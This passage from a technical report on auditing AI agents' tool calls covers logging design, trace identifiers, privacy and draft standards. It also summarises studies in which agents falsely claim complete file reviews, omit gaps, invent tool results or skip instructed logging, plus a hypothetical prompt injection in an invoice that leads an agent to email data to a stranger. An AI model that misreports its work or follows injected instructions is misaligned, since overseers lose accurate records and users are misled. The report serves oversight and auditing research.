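Even when a separate logging call works, it can use many extra tokens, because the host may have to send the whole context to the model again. In Hu and colleagues' tests on GitHub tasks, a simple request for one logging call raised Claude Sonnet 4's average use from 49,500 tokens to 75,400.

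### Why the entry can differ from the call

These failures all happen because the log entry and the real call are separate outputs of the model. A host's dispatching function writes its entry while handling the call and copies the data from the call itself. With `log_step`, the model's output determines whether an entry is written, when, and what it contains.

A server's owner can force the model to log calls to the server's tools. For example, `log_step` could return a receipt number, and the mail tool could reject any call without a valid one. But the mail server's owner can already log those calls with a wrapper, and can't make the ledger vendor require receipts. A receipt also proves only that the model wrote an entry, not that the entry is accurate.

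A gateway and relays are a better option and can usually be set up instead, because a person who can add a logging server to the host's configuration can often edit the entries for the other servers too.

### Scoring the invoice log

Suppose the file written by `log_step` holds 17 entries after the invoice run. The company can check them against the logs of the three servers, which together contain all 21 calls. It lets each entry match at most one call:

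| Type of call | Real calls | Entries | Entries that match a real call |
|---|---|---|---|
| File read | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Ledger query | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 17 | 16 |

Recall is the share of real calls that have an entry, and precision is the share of entries that match a real call:

recall = 16 / 21 = 76%

precision = 16 / 17 = 94%

A log with 94% precision can still mislead an auditor. Two of the real file reads have no entry. Suppose the one false entry records the opening of the twelfth invoice, which the agent never opened. The log would then list ten opened invoices, and an auditor who relied on it would ask about the two missing from the log, which the agent did open, instead of the twelfth.

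The company couldn't have calculated either figure from the model's entries alone. It also has to decide how closely the arguments in an entry must match those in the call. If it requires identical arguments, each paraphrased entry lowers both figures, because the entry matches no call and the call has no matching entry. A duplicate entry, like the one in Tenable's demonstration, lowers only precision.

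### Whether models follow instructions about tools

Tenable gives no rates, and Hu and colleagues tested only one entry per run. Tests of other instructions about tools give some idea of how reliably a model would log every call.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool to answer correctly because the task used made-up values that it was unlikely to guess. The share of these 750 tasks on which a model failed to make a valid tool call ranged from 11.8% (Grok-4.3) to 28.5% (Qwen2.5-7B).

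The other 250 tasks needed no tool. Most models rarely or never called one on these tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B called one on 98% of them. It also made no valid call on 21% of the tasks where it needed a tool, so a model that calls tools too often can still miss necessary calls.

Soni left two other models out of the ranking because they made no valid tool calls on any task that needed one. Some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. One of the two, mistral-7b, may have failed partly because of the software that parsed its calls.

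Models might skip a logging tool more or less often than they skipped the tools in Soni's test. The invoice agent might skip more calls because it can finish its task without logging anything, whereas a model that skipped a tool in the test lost its source for the right answer. But a logging tool's description can require a call every time, which might reduce skipping because it leaves the model less to judge than Soni's tasks did.

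In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, and Shin counted them as complying if they opened each file individually instead of using a tool that handled many at once. With the wording "check these files", no model complied in any of 60 sessions. With "do NOT batch read", compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini.

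Shin's main result, the 0%, is hard to interpret. The words "check these files" don't forbid a batch call, so the figure could reflect what models do by default. But Shin also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, which suggests that the full prompt did describe the procedure. The results for "do NOT batch read" are clearer, and show that an explicit instruction works very well on some models and hardly at all on others.

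Two of Shin's other tasks are closer to logging. In one, the model had to read a file and report its findings before continuing. Compliance averaged 63%, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the other, the model had to record a rationale for each decision, and compliance averaged 97%. By contrast, models that had to mask personal data before analysing it skipped that step in 96% of sessions, even though they had no batch tool.

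Shin attributes this pattern to training that rewards the model's text without checking its actions. A written rationale makes an answer look better, but masking data first doesn't. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because none of the experiments changed the training reward.

A tool description may also be a poor place for an instruction. Shin compared instructions in the system prompt, the user's message and the tool layer, and reports 26% compliance for the tool layer against a comparison figure of 55%. Overall, wording mattered more than position, explaining 35.8% of the variation in compliance compared with 8.9% for position.

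One correcting message restored compliance in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default wording. But somebody has to notice the lapse first, which is hard to do from the model's text alone. Nine people read the text of several sessions without seeing the tool calls, and by majority vote they recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied.

Shin also offers a theorem, based on a standard result in information theory, that no reader of the text alone can recover the part of an agent's behaviour that the text leaves undetermined. This is close to true by definition, and text can still carry much information about behaviour. But the theorem does apply to model-called logging. If the model left a call out of its entries, a reader cannot reliably recover that call from them.

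An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, describes a much smaller test of five models, with 148 trials in total and 6 to 14 per condition. Qwen3 32B obeyed an instruction never to use a search tool in only 67% of trials. When the author asked it for Apple's share price without giving it any tools, it mentioned a nonexistent price tool in its reasoning and answered with a price of $193.67.

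According to the post, the Llama models passed, but its table shows Llama 4 Scout with the same 16.7% rate of false claims about tool use as Qwen3. With so few trials, one or two different answers could change these rates considerably. The page also carries LessWrong's notice against LLM-generated work, apparently because a moderator rejected the post. The post is best read as a set of examples.

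Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests, and current models may follow instructions more reliably. The differences between models in the same test are a stronger reason for caution, because they suggest that a logging instruction tuned to one model may not work after the next upgrade.

### The chance of a complete log

A model could be far more reliable than most of those in the tests and still leave gaps. Suppose it logs each call with probability *p* = 0.98, and whether it logs one call has no influence on whether it logs another. The chance that a run of *n* calls has a complete log is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

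21 calls: 0.98<sup>21</sup> = 0.65

100 calls: 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 0.13

About a third of invoice runs would therefore be missing at least one log entry. A 95% chance of a complete log over 100 calls would require *p* to be about 0.9995, or one missed entry in roughly 2,000 calls.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. The model's earlier calls stay in its context as examples, so it may keep logging or skipping entries as it did before. A single problem, such as a misread tool description or a logging server that stops responding, can also affect many entries at once.

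Shin's results also suggest that some lapses are systematic rather than random. Compliance with the file-reading procedure was 0% across 45 sessions at three settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. These results compare whole sessions, so they don't directly measure how misses cluster within a run.

The share of runs with complete logs depends heavily on how missed calls cluster. If 98 runs out of 100 log everything and the other two log nothing, the model logs 98% of calls on average and 98% of its logs are complete, however long the runs are. At the other extreme, if no run of the 21-call invoice task misses more than one call, the same average gives a complete log in only 58% of runs, because 21 × 0.02 = 0.42 of them have a gap. For 100-call runs with the same average, the share of complete logs can be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

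The company should therefore measure the share of complete logs directly, by repeating the task and comparing each log with the servers' records. It should also check which calls are missing. If the model tends to stop logging when a tool fails and it has to improvise, the log will have gaps where an investigator most needs it, even if most logs are complete.

### Asking the model for a reason

A host can record that the agent queried the ledger for INV-07, but not what the query was for. Only the model can state a purpose for the call, and that statement can be useful to a reviewer. The safest way to collect it is a required argument on the real tool, not a separate logging tool. In the definition of the mail tool, it could look like this:

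```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Why the task needs this call, in one sentence."
      }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The reason is now part of the call, so the model can't send the email and then skip a separate call to log the reason. The server can reject a call without a reason, and any software that logs the arguments will record the reason with them. This prevents skipped, late and combined entries, but the model can still give a false or empty reason, such as "needed for the task".

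The models in Shin's study followed the instruction to record a rationale 97% of the time, and the lowest of the six reached 88%, which suggests that models will usually fill in a rationale field. A required argument should do better because the server can reject calls that lack it. However, Shin checked only whether each decision came with a rationale, not whether the rationale was true, and cites earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from what had determined their answers.

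The log should therefore store the reason as a claim, under a name such as `claimed_reason`, separate from the fields that software fills in. A reviewer can then compare the two. If the reason for a ledger query is "compare INV-08 with the ledger" but the query is for INV-07, something has gone wrong. If the reason for the email is "all 12 invoices checked, sending the result", the reviewer can compare it with the 11 file reads. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a model can write a plausible reason for a call it shouldn't have made.

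For the same reason, a server shouldn't use the field to decide whether to allow a call. A malicious instruction in an invoice could lead the model to send data to a stranger and supply an acceptable reason for the model to enter in the field.

Stated reasons can also reveal information to a tool's owner. If the ledger tool required one, the vendor might learn why the company was checking a certain supplier, which the invoice number wouldn't show. A company that controls the host or a gateway can avoid this by adding the `reason` argument to the tool list the model receives. It then logs the reason and removes it before the call goes to the vendor. The company should first run the task with and without the argument, because having to state a reason may change which calls the model makes.

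## What each record should contain and how to join records from several servers

Only the model can give a reason for a call, but software can fill in the rest of the record. The company has to choose the fields in advance, because nobody can reliably add a missing recipient or version number later. It also has to plan for records that other parties write. The host and the ledger vendor each record the same query, and an auditor can compare the two records only if something in them shows that they describe the same query.

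### A minimum record

| Fields | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Run, call and parent identifiers | Which run does the call belong to, and did the main agent or a subagent make it? |
| Trace and span identifiers | Which records in other systems describe the same call? |
| Model and host version | Which software produced the call? |
| Server, tool name and schema version | Which tool did the agent call, and what definition of it did the model receive? |
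| Arguments, or a hash of them | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? |
| Agent and user identity | Which agent made the call, and for whom? |
| Authorization | What permitted the call, and who approved it? |
| Start and end time | When did the call happen, and did a reply arrive? |
| Result and error | What did the tool return? |
| Attempt number | Is this a new call or another try at an earlier one? |

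The host's record of the invoice email could look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "written_by": "host",
  "run_id": "run-0417",
  "call_id": "call-21",
  "parent_call_id": null,
  "attempt": 1,
  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b3d84f26a1f0c29e64b7d815",
  "span_id": "2d9f6b01c47ae358",
  "parent_span_id": "91b0e4d27f3c6a85",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08-15",
  "host": { "name": "invoice-agent", "version": "1.0" },
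  "tool": {
    "server": "mail",
    "name": "send_email",
    "schema_sha256": "5e0c91…"
  },
  "arguments": {
    "to": "finance@example.com",
    "body": "All 12 invoices match the ledger."
  },
  "claimed_reason": "All 12 invoices checked, sending the result.",
  "agent_id": "spiffe://example.com/agents/invoice",
  "user_id": "user-4821",
  "authorization": {
    "decision": "allowed",
    "grant_id": "grant-5077",
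    "approved_by": "user-4821",
    "approved_at": "2026-09-21T09:14:28.350Z"
  },
  "started_at": "2026-09-21T09:14:31.120Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-09-21T09:14:32.460Z",
  "outcome": "no error reported",
  "error": null,
  "result": { "text": "Queued", "message_id": "m-88213" }
}
```

The host writes the first fields before it sends the call, so a crash before the reply leaves the record without an end time.

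One run can include several traces. The company decides what counts as a run, but tracing software may start a new trace partway through, for example after each user message. If each record has both a run identifier and a trace identifier, an auditor can collect all the traces of one run.

The host should record the model version that the model service reports in its response, because the name in the host's request may be a general one that the provider later points at a newer model. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also calls for identifiers of the tool schemas and of each control, such as an approval gate, so that a deployed agent can be checked against the one its operator documented. Most of these values don't change during a run, so the host can store them once in a record for the whole run, along with the system prompt.

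A tool's schema defines the arguments it accepts. The schema can change while the tool's name stays the same, and the same arguments may then mean something else. If the ledger vendor changed the meaning of an empty list of invoice numbers from "none" to "all invoices", anyone using the new definition would misread an old record that contains an empty list. The host can save each version of the definition once and put its hash in every record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.

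The record has separate fields for the agent and the user because the mail server's login may identify only one of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also includes the organization that deploys the agent and any subagents in the chain of responsibility.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, already has fields that can identify both the agent and the user. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), puts the agent in a token's `client_id` field and the user in its `sub` field. The agent's identifier has to remain stable because audit records depend on it. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of MCP that attaches identity,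 delegation and risk details to every operation. MCP doesn't include this extension, so hosts and servers have to record these details themselves.

The authorization field should point to evidence outside the host. Kasselman and colleagues write that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself, and that the agent must tie it to a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. In a constructed example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent's record of an email includes the grant's ID as `grant_id`. The authorization server's log shows that a user approved that grant three seconds before the email, for the same recipient and attachment. Without `grant_id`, an auditor would have to guess from the time which approval applied to the email.

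### How the identifier travels from host to server

A correlation identifier is a value that every record of the same call or run carries. Hosts commonly use W3C Trace Context, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium for passing such identifiers between programs. Tracing software groups related work into a trace and calls each operation in it a span. When the host sends the invoice email, it adds a `traceparent` to the request's `_meta` object:

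```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b3d84f26a1f0c29e64b7d815-2d9f6b01c47ae358-01"
  }
}
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace identifier, the identifier of the host's span and a set of flags. The mail server copies the trace identifier into its own record, creates a new span identifier for its own work and stores the host's span as the parent. It then passes a new `traceparent`, with its own span identifier, to the mail system:

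| Record written by | Trace | Span | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | `7c1e…` | `2d9f…` | `91b0…` (the run) |
| Mail server | `7c1e…` | `a640…` | `2d9f…` |
| Mail system | `7c1e…` | `0be7…` | `a640…` |

To find the mail server's record of call 21, an auditor searches trace `7c1e…` for a record whose parent is `2d9f…`.

A finalized Model Context Protocol proposal sets the key names. Besides `traceparent`, it covers `tracestate`, which holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage`, which holds any other values the sender wants to pass along. By convention, keys in `_meta` start with a domain name, but these three don't, because existing software looks for the short names. A developer who sent `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break the trace. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that the identifier travels in the message rather than in an HTTP header,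 so the same method works for local servers. The 11 file reads can therefore join the same trace as the email.

Trace Context carries only identifiers. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions add standard names for the other fields so that one program can read another's records. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists attributes for the protocol, including `mcp.method.name` and `mcp.protocol.version`. The tool's name belongs in `gen_ai.tool.name`. OpenObserve warns developers against using `mcp.tool.name`, which the conventions don't define.

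These names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, the repository had no official release and still listed the generative AI conventions as "Development". The database company Greptime (2026) considered building on them a reasonable bet because the core concepts had settled. But two programs that both follow OpenTelemetry may use different names, because OpenTelemetry told developers in the April 2026 text of *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* not to change the default output of software that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions. A company that combines records from several programs should store the version of the conventions with each record.

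Engineers mainly use traces to find faults and often keep only a sample of them to save space. In the example, the final `01` in `traceparent` means that the sender may have recorded the trace, but doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. An audit log must include every call, so it shouldn't go through a pipeline that samples. The host can write its audit records to a separate store and still include the trace and span identifiers.

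### What breaks the chain

If the host sends the email again after a broken connection, the retry can make one call look like two. The second record should keep `call-21`, raise the attempt number to 2 and have a new span identifier. An auditor can then count one email that the model requested and check both spans to see whether the mail server sent it once or twice. If the model reads an error and decides to repeat the call, that is a new call with a new identifier. A request that the host sends again after an `input_required` reply belongs to the original call, but the host should label it as a continuation, since nothing failed.

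If the host sends all nine ledger queries at once, the order of the vendor's entries doesn't show which query each one describes. Span identifiers can be used to match them, provided that each call has its own. A host that keeps the current span in one shared variable can overwrite it while an earlier call is still in progress and send two calls with the same identifier. Developers can test for this by sending many calls at once and searching the log for duplicate identifiers.

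A subagent may run in another process and start its own trace, which makes its calls look like an unrelated run. To prevent this, the main agent's host should give the subagent the run identifier and a `traceparent`, and the subagent's host should record the call that started it as `parent_call_id`. A gateway that adds its own span to the trace replaces the host's span identifier with its own before forwarding the request. The server's record then has the gateway's span as its parent, so an auditor needs the gateway's record to connect the server's record to the host's.

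When agents and people share credentials, an account name may not show who acted. In another constructed case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a mail gateway lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent its own credential that people can't use would rule out the last explanation. The gateway could also record which client program sent each message.

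Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. Suppose the host sends a ledger query at 09:12:05.000 and receives the answer at 09:12:05.400, but the vendor's log has the query arriving at 09:12:08.150 and the answer leaving at 09:12:08.250. Sorted by time, the vendor appears to receive the query after the host already has the answer. If the message takes about as long in each direction, an auditor can estimate how far ahead the vendor's clock is:

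offset = [(arrival − sending) + (vendor's reply − receipt)] / 2

offset = (3.150 + 2.850) / 2 = 3.000 seconds

The host waited 0.4 seconds and the vendor spent 0.1 seconds of that on the query, so the journeys took 0.3 seconds in total. Even if the whole delay fell in one direction, the estimate would be wrong by at most half that total, 0.15 seconds. Parent and span identifiers show which operation started which without relying on clocks, so auditors need this correction mainly for records that lack those identifiers.

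Some servers drop the identifier. According to StudioMeyer's *mcp-otel*, a small tracing package, MCP transports must pass the trace keys through unchanged, but the server's developer still has to read and store them. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds trace context to outgoing tool calls. Its code for reading that context covers only servers that run in the same process and use version 1.x of the official `mcp` package. Version 2.x passes the context on natively. A remote server on version 1.x therefore depends on its own developer to add tracing. An outside vendor may also deliberately discard customers' identifiers and start a new trace.

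The company can ask the ledger vendor to include the vendor's request number with each answer, and the host can store that number in the result field, as it does with the mail system's `message_id`. The auditor can then join the records without any tracing software at the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the auditor has to match on the credential, the arguments and an approximate time. This works if a query about INV-07 appears only once, but the auditor can't tell apart two identical queries sent close together.

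The sender of a request fills in both the trace identifier and the client's name, so neither proves who sent the request. Anyone who learns a trace identifier can attach false requests to that trace, so servers should use the identifier only to find related records.

### Detail and privacy

A record with full arguments and results contains whatever the agent handled. The invoice log would hold the contents of 11 invoices, including suppliers' bank details, where more people might read them. Leaving this content out makes the log less useful. According to OpenObserve, finding the cause of a bad model response usually requires the actual prompt and answer, which telemetry conventions leave out by default. A company that relies on a standard export should therefore check whether the export includes arguments.

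The company can remove some data without much loss. No investigation needs a working password or access token, so the software that writes the log should delete these first. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead. For other fields, the tool's developer can mark each argument as safe to store, sensitive or secret, and the logging code can follow those marks. The code should replace any value it removes with a visible substitute, such as `"[bank account removed]"`, because an auditor who finds an empty field can't tell whether the agent supplied a value. Free text, such as an email body, is harder to filter because it can contain anything, and pattern-matching software will miss some personal data and remove some harmless text.

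A record can store a hash in place of a large file or a long text. If the invoice email had an attachment, the host could store its hash, and anyone who later obtained the file could check that it was the one the agent sent. If every copy of the file is lost, the hash can't show what it contained. The host and server must hash exactly the same bytes for their hashes to match. Two JSON objects with the same fields in a different order have different hashes, so both parties need to put the arguments into an agreed standard form first.

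Hashing protects a value only if nobody can guess it. Suppose the log stores the SHA-256 hash of an invoice amount, and a reader knows that no invoice exceeds 10,000 euros. That leaves about one million possible amounts in cents. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one whose hash matches the logged hash. The same attack works on invoice numbers, dates of birth and the email addresses of a company's staff. It fails on an access token because the token contains a long random or signed part that nobody could guess.

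Adding a random value, known as a salt, before hashing doesn't prevent this attack if the salt is stored beside the hash, because the attacker can include it in each guess. A keyed hash such as HMAC uses a secret key, so a reader without the key can't test guesses. A few people who may need to check a value should keep the key outside the log. They can still test guesses, and an outside auditor has to ask them for help or for the key.

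The company can also split each record into two parts. The first contains the identifiers, versions, times, outcome and any arguments that determine the effect, such as an email's recipient. The second contains the full text, in a store that only investigators can open and that logs each access. The company can then delete the full text earlier and keep the first part. If a hash chain protects the log, this also avoids removing entries from it, which would look like tampering.

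Trace identifiers pose a smaller privacy risk. If the nine ledger queries share a trace identifier, the vendor learns that they came from the same run, which the queries alone might not reveal. A host can avoid this by sending a fresh trace identifier with each query and keeping a private table that links the identifiers to the run. It should also keep names and account numbers out of `baggage`, because every system that handles the request may receive it.

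How long to keep each part of a record depends on when questions about it are likely to arise. If the company reviews its accounts once a year, a log deleted after 30 days won't help with most invoices. A record of who approved a payment may be worth keeping until the review, but the full text of a harmless file read seldom is. For records that a second party keeps as a check on the agent, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends storing only the fields needed to apply the agreed rule, and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept.

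### What the law and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers. It would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not the invoice agent. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

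Article 12 doesn't list the fields of a tool-call record. Two standards may supply more detail, but neither was final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had been at stage 50.20 since 28 August, meaning the vote on its final draft had started. prEN 18229-1, a European standard that covers logging, had the status "Under Approval" on 29 September. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which gives both dates, finds that current guidance doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. That finding doesn't cover the two standards, because the paper was written without access to their texts.

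The IETF draft has a list of fields. A working group adopted the document by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with a draft called AI Identity Management System, or AIMS. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues required audit events to record at least:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
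- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any assessment of risk or of the agent's condition that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

AIMS still has seven minimum fields, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticizes them for leaving out the arguments that determine an action's effect. In the invoice example, a record with only these fields would show that the agent asked to use `send_email` and that the authorization server allowed it. If the agent had sent the same message to a stranger, the record could differ only in its time and identifier. The July list also has no field for the result, so the record wouldn't show whether the mail server accepted the email. OWASP, a software security non-profit, does recommend recording the arguments that determine an action's effect.

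The omission fits the draft's purpose, which is to control who may do what. Another draft submitted to the IETF notes that the July version left the format of the evidence to implementers. AIMS is unfinished, and its "MUST" creates no legal duty. A company that wants to follow it can start from the email record above, which covers the first five items. It would have to add a field for the risk assessment and write a separate record whenever someone withdraws the agent's access.

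## How accurately agents report their own work

The email in the invoice run contains the sentence "All 12 invoices match the ledger." An employee who reads only that email has no reason to look at the log, which shows that the agent never opened the twelfth invoice. Several research groups have compared agents' reports with the records of the same runs to find out how common such errors are. The error rates they found range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the groups counted different things under different conditions.

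### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models tasks much like the invoice check. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks covering 100 to 519 files each, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, so an agent that read only some of the files could have said so.

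To decide whether an agent had read a file, Smyth and colleagues looked at what its tools returned, not at which commands it ran:

1. Before the runs, they took every non-empty line of every file, converted it to lower case and removed punctuation and extra spaces.
2. They kept only the lines that appeared in a single file.
3. After each run, they searched the tool results that had reached the model or its subagents. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared there.

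In the invoice example, a line with an invoice number would identify one file, but "Payment due within 30 days" might appear on every invoice. A file name in a directory listing wouldn't show that the file's text reached the model. The method needs a log that stores results as well as arguments, because a command to print a whole folder doesn't show how much of the text the model received.

Although a single line was enough for a file to count as touched, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. In the other 19.6%, it admitted that it hadn't covered everything.

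| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
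| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The ranking of models depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims and Opus 5 the eighth fewest, but Opus 5 has the lowest rate of misleading reports once unmentioned gaps are included.

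In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent never mentioned the 85 modules it hadn't opened.

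Each task also contained between one and four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The misses came mostly from code that never reached the agent, not from the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that admitted a gap missed more defects (76.8%), but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

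In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to use subagents or to work alone, with 600 runs in each condition. Subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. However, these percentages cover only the incomplete reviews, and there were fewer of those with subagents. Across all 600 runs in each condition, requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183.

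The file counts come from a fixed calculation, but a model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the report from each incomplete run as an overclaim, an omission or an admission. It judged all 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. This shows that the judge is consistent, but a person might still disagree with it. Most of the inconsistent verdicts differed on whether a report had claimed full coverage or had failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure for these two categories, 80.4%, is more stable than the figure for either one.

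Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The 67.9% therefore isn't an estimate for ordinary work, and an agent with only 12 short invoices to read might do much better.

### What a short report leaves out

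*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measures how much of a run the final message mentions, using 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. It splits each message into claims and matches each claim to at most one tool call. Omission is then the share of calls that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (calls matched by a claim / all calls)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a final message, agents reported about one in eleven of their actions on average (mean omission 0.906).

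Omission doesn't measure whether a report is true. Suppose the invoice agent checked only 11 of the 12 invoices but wrote, "I checked all 12 invoices and emailed the result." If the first claim matches one file read and the second matches the email, omission is 1 − 2/21 = 0.90. The accurate sentence "I checked 11 of the 12 invoices and emailed the result" would have the same score.

A high omission score is also almost unavoidable because summaries are meant to be short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Even if each of those four claims matched a different action, omission would be 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it would be a poor warning sign of bad work.

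The same study tried to measure false claims. Simple rules handled about half of the matching, and a model adjudicator decided most of the rest. Overall, this process found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims. To test the adjudicator, a person then judged 99 of its claims without seeing its verdicts:

| | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 |
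| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce:

chance agreement = (36/99 × 66/99) + (63/99 × 33/99) = 0.455

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The adjudicator's agreement with the person is too low to rely on, so the study draws no conclusion from the 35.3%. The adjudicator accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted, so its errors mostly favoured the agent. The true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably higher, but the 99 claims were chosen to cover the different verdicts, so they can't be used to estimate how much higher.

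### False claims in real coding sessions

Human judgments give a better estimate. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one author labelled the claims in 435 reports from the same collection of sessions, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the records showed. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

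This rate includes more kinds of errors than OverclaimBench does, such as wrong counts and wrong explanations of a bug. It is also calculated over all the sampled reports, whereas the 80.4% covers only runs that had already fallen short.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category:

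| Category | Share | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities, actions or check results | The agent reported 14 pending tasks, but the directory listing showed 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source, object or version | The agent reported a new version as healthy, but the health check described the old one |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished work, unhandled conditions, or a partial check treated as proof | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
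| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes or incorrect technical rules | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the requested pull request. A reviewer who saw only the passing tests could easily have accepted the report.

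The categories describe errors that users noticed. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a file that the agent never read, so the table may understate false claims about coverage. The cases came from an earlier study by Tang and colleagues, which has a similar limitation because it identified reporting problems through developers' corrections and objections. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in that study's 20,574 coding sessions, which is a share of episodes, not of sessions.

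In Yang and colleagues' cases, correcting a false claim took a mean of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### Invented answers after a tool fails
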